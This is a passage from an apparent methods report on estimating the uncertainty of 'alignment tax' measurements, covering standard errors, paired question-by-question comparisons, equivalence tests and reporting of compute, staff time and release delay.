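A benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained, and a different selection would give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to estimate this uncertainty. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is

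SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. On AIME24, s1.1-32B scored 40% before safety training, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or 8.9 percentage points. On GPQA, DeepSeek-32B scored 55.56%, with a standard error of 3.5 points.

A tax is the difference between two scores, so it is more uncertain than either. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the tax is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). The table applies this formula to some of the scores Huang and colleagues published.

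| Model and safety data | Test | Before / after | Questions lost, net | Fall in points | Standard error of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, SafeChain | AIME24 | 40.0% / 30.0% | 3 of 30 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| s1.1-32B, SafeChain | GPQA | 58.6% / 51.5% | 14 of 198 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| s1.1-32B, SafeChain | MATH500 | 91.6% / 87.4% | 21 of 500 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-32B, SafeChain | GPQA | 55.6% / 54.5% | 2 of 198 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
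| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | GPQA | 58.6% / 35.4% | 46 of 198 | 23.2 | 4.9 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the fall after DirectRefusal, which is almost five times its standard error. The evidence that SafeChain lowers scores is weaker. Of its three effects on s1.1-32B, only the smallest, 4.2 points on MATH500, is more than twice its standard error. Chance could also explain why SafeChain seemed to lower DeepSeek-32B's GPQA score by six points less than s1.1-32B's, a gap that Huang and colleagues attributed to familiar wording.

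These calculations overstate the uncertainty, because each model answered the same questions before and after training. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so much of that effect disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference question by question. If a model loses L right answers and gains G, the standard error of the fall is approximately

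SE = √(L + G − (L − G)² / n) / n

With 12 answers lost and 10 gained on GPQA, this gives 2.4 points instead of 5.0. On AIME24, it gives 5.5 points if the model lost three answers and gained none, but 9.8 if it lost six and gained three. The total score is the same in both AIME24 cases, so researchers need to publish the result for each question.

Even three losses and no gains would be weak evidence, because if each change were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

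A model's answers also vary between runs, and according to *evalci* (2026), its scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking each question several times reduces this variation. Under Miller's illustrative assumptions, a test with 198 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. By the same formula, a 30-question test could detect a difference of about 34 points with one answer per question, or 19 with ten, so repeating questions cannot make up for having too few of them.

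Related questions add less information than unrelated ones. The DROP benchmark often has several questions about one passage, and when Miller accounted for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If InstructGPT's scores were similarly uncertain, its remaining loss of about two points on DROP with examples in the prompt could be noise.

Researchers also need to decide what their score should describe. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A claim that safety training harms reasoning is about the wider population, so it needs the larger margin of error that comes with estimating accuracy on that population.

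Failing to detect a difference does not show that the tax is zero. For DeepSeek-32B on GPQA, the unpaired 95% interval runs from a gain of about 9 points to a loss of about 11. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible. If they choose two points, they can claim no meaningful tax only when the whole interval lies between −2 and +2. They also compare two samples from the same model to check that the method does not find a difference where none exists.

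Results should include gains as well as losses. In the paper on SAVeR², Sun and colleagues define the tax as zero whenever the score rises. If safety training had no effect and the standard error were five points, this definition would give an average tax of about two points over many experiments, because chance gains would count as zero and could not offset chance losses.

### Record computing, staff time and delay

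A method can have a small performance tax because its developers used more of other resources. Researchers should therefore report the computing needed to train and run the model, the staff time and any delay alongside the performance scores. Huang and colleagues found that training on SafeChain took about 50% longer than the ten-minute DirectRefusal run, mainly because SafeChain's examples are longer.

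The staff time a method requires depends on how much of the existing process it changes. The method in *Alignment Pretraining* adds synthetic text to the training data and needs no new algorithm, so it should be fairly easy to adopt. A method that requires a new training system could take engineers much more time, even if it used no more computing.

The useful measure of delay is how far the release date moved. Under the EU code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of a severe risk, but a company that runs them alongside other work may delay its release by less than that.

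### Objections to the procedure

Under this procedure, testing two safety methods at five strengths, with three learning rates each, takes up to 30 training runs instead of two. At ten minutes a run, a university group could finish in five hours, but few organisations could afford 30 reinforcement learning runs on a leading model. The International Network acknowledges that outside testers have limited resources but does not say what they should do first. Publishing results for each question and testing averaged weights are good places to start because they need few resources. Supporting a claim that an alignment tax is unavoidable, or that a new method has removed it, requires more thorough tuning.

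A long search can also produce a good score by luck. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally able and each score has an independent error of 3.5 points. On average, the best score will be about 6.5 points above that version's real ability. If researchers search only among safety-trained versions, this error could hide a real tax. Searching equally hard for a good baseline cancels some of the error, and a separate final test removes it, at least until many groups have tuned their methods to the same public questions. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will initially focus on models that work with images as well as text.

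Companies have good reason not to release helpful-only models, because these models would help people do harm. Under the EU code, companies don't have to create one, and they should consider the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access. Restricted access limits who can repeat a measurement, but a company could still publish a helpful-only model's results for each question on harmless tests and let outside evaluators verify them. Without this verification, readers would have to trust a company that benefits from reporting a low alignment tax.

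The lowest achievable tax may also be the wrong figure for a particular decision. Suppose specialists reduce a method's tax to one point after 30 training runs, while a small company using the default settings loses 15. If the company has no time to tune the method, the 15-point figure better predicts its loss. A government judging whether a safety rule would necessarily make products worse should give more weight to the one-point result. Researchers can help both by publishing the tax with default settings, the lowest tax they found and the work needed to reach it.
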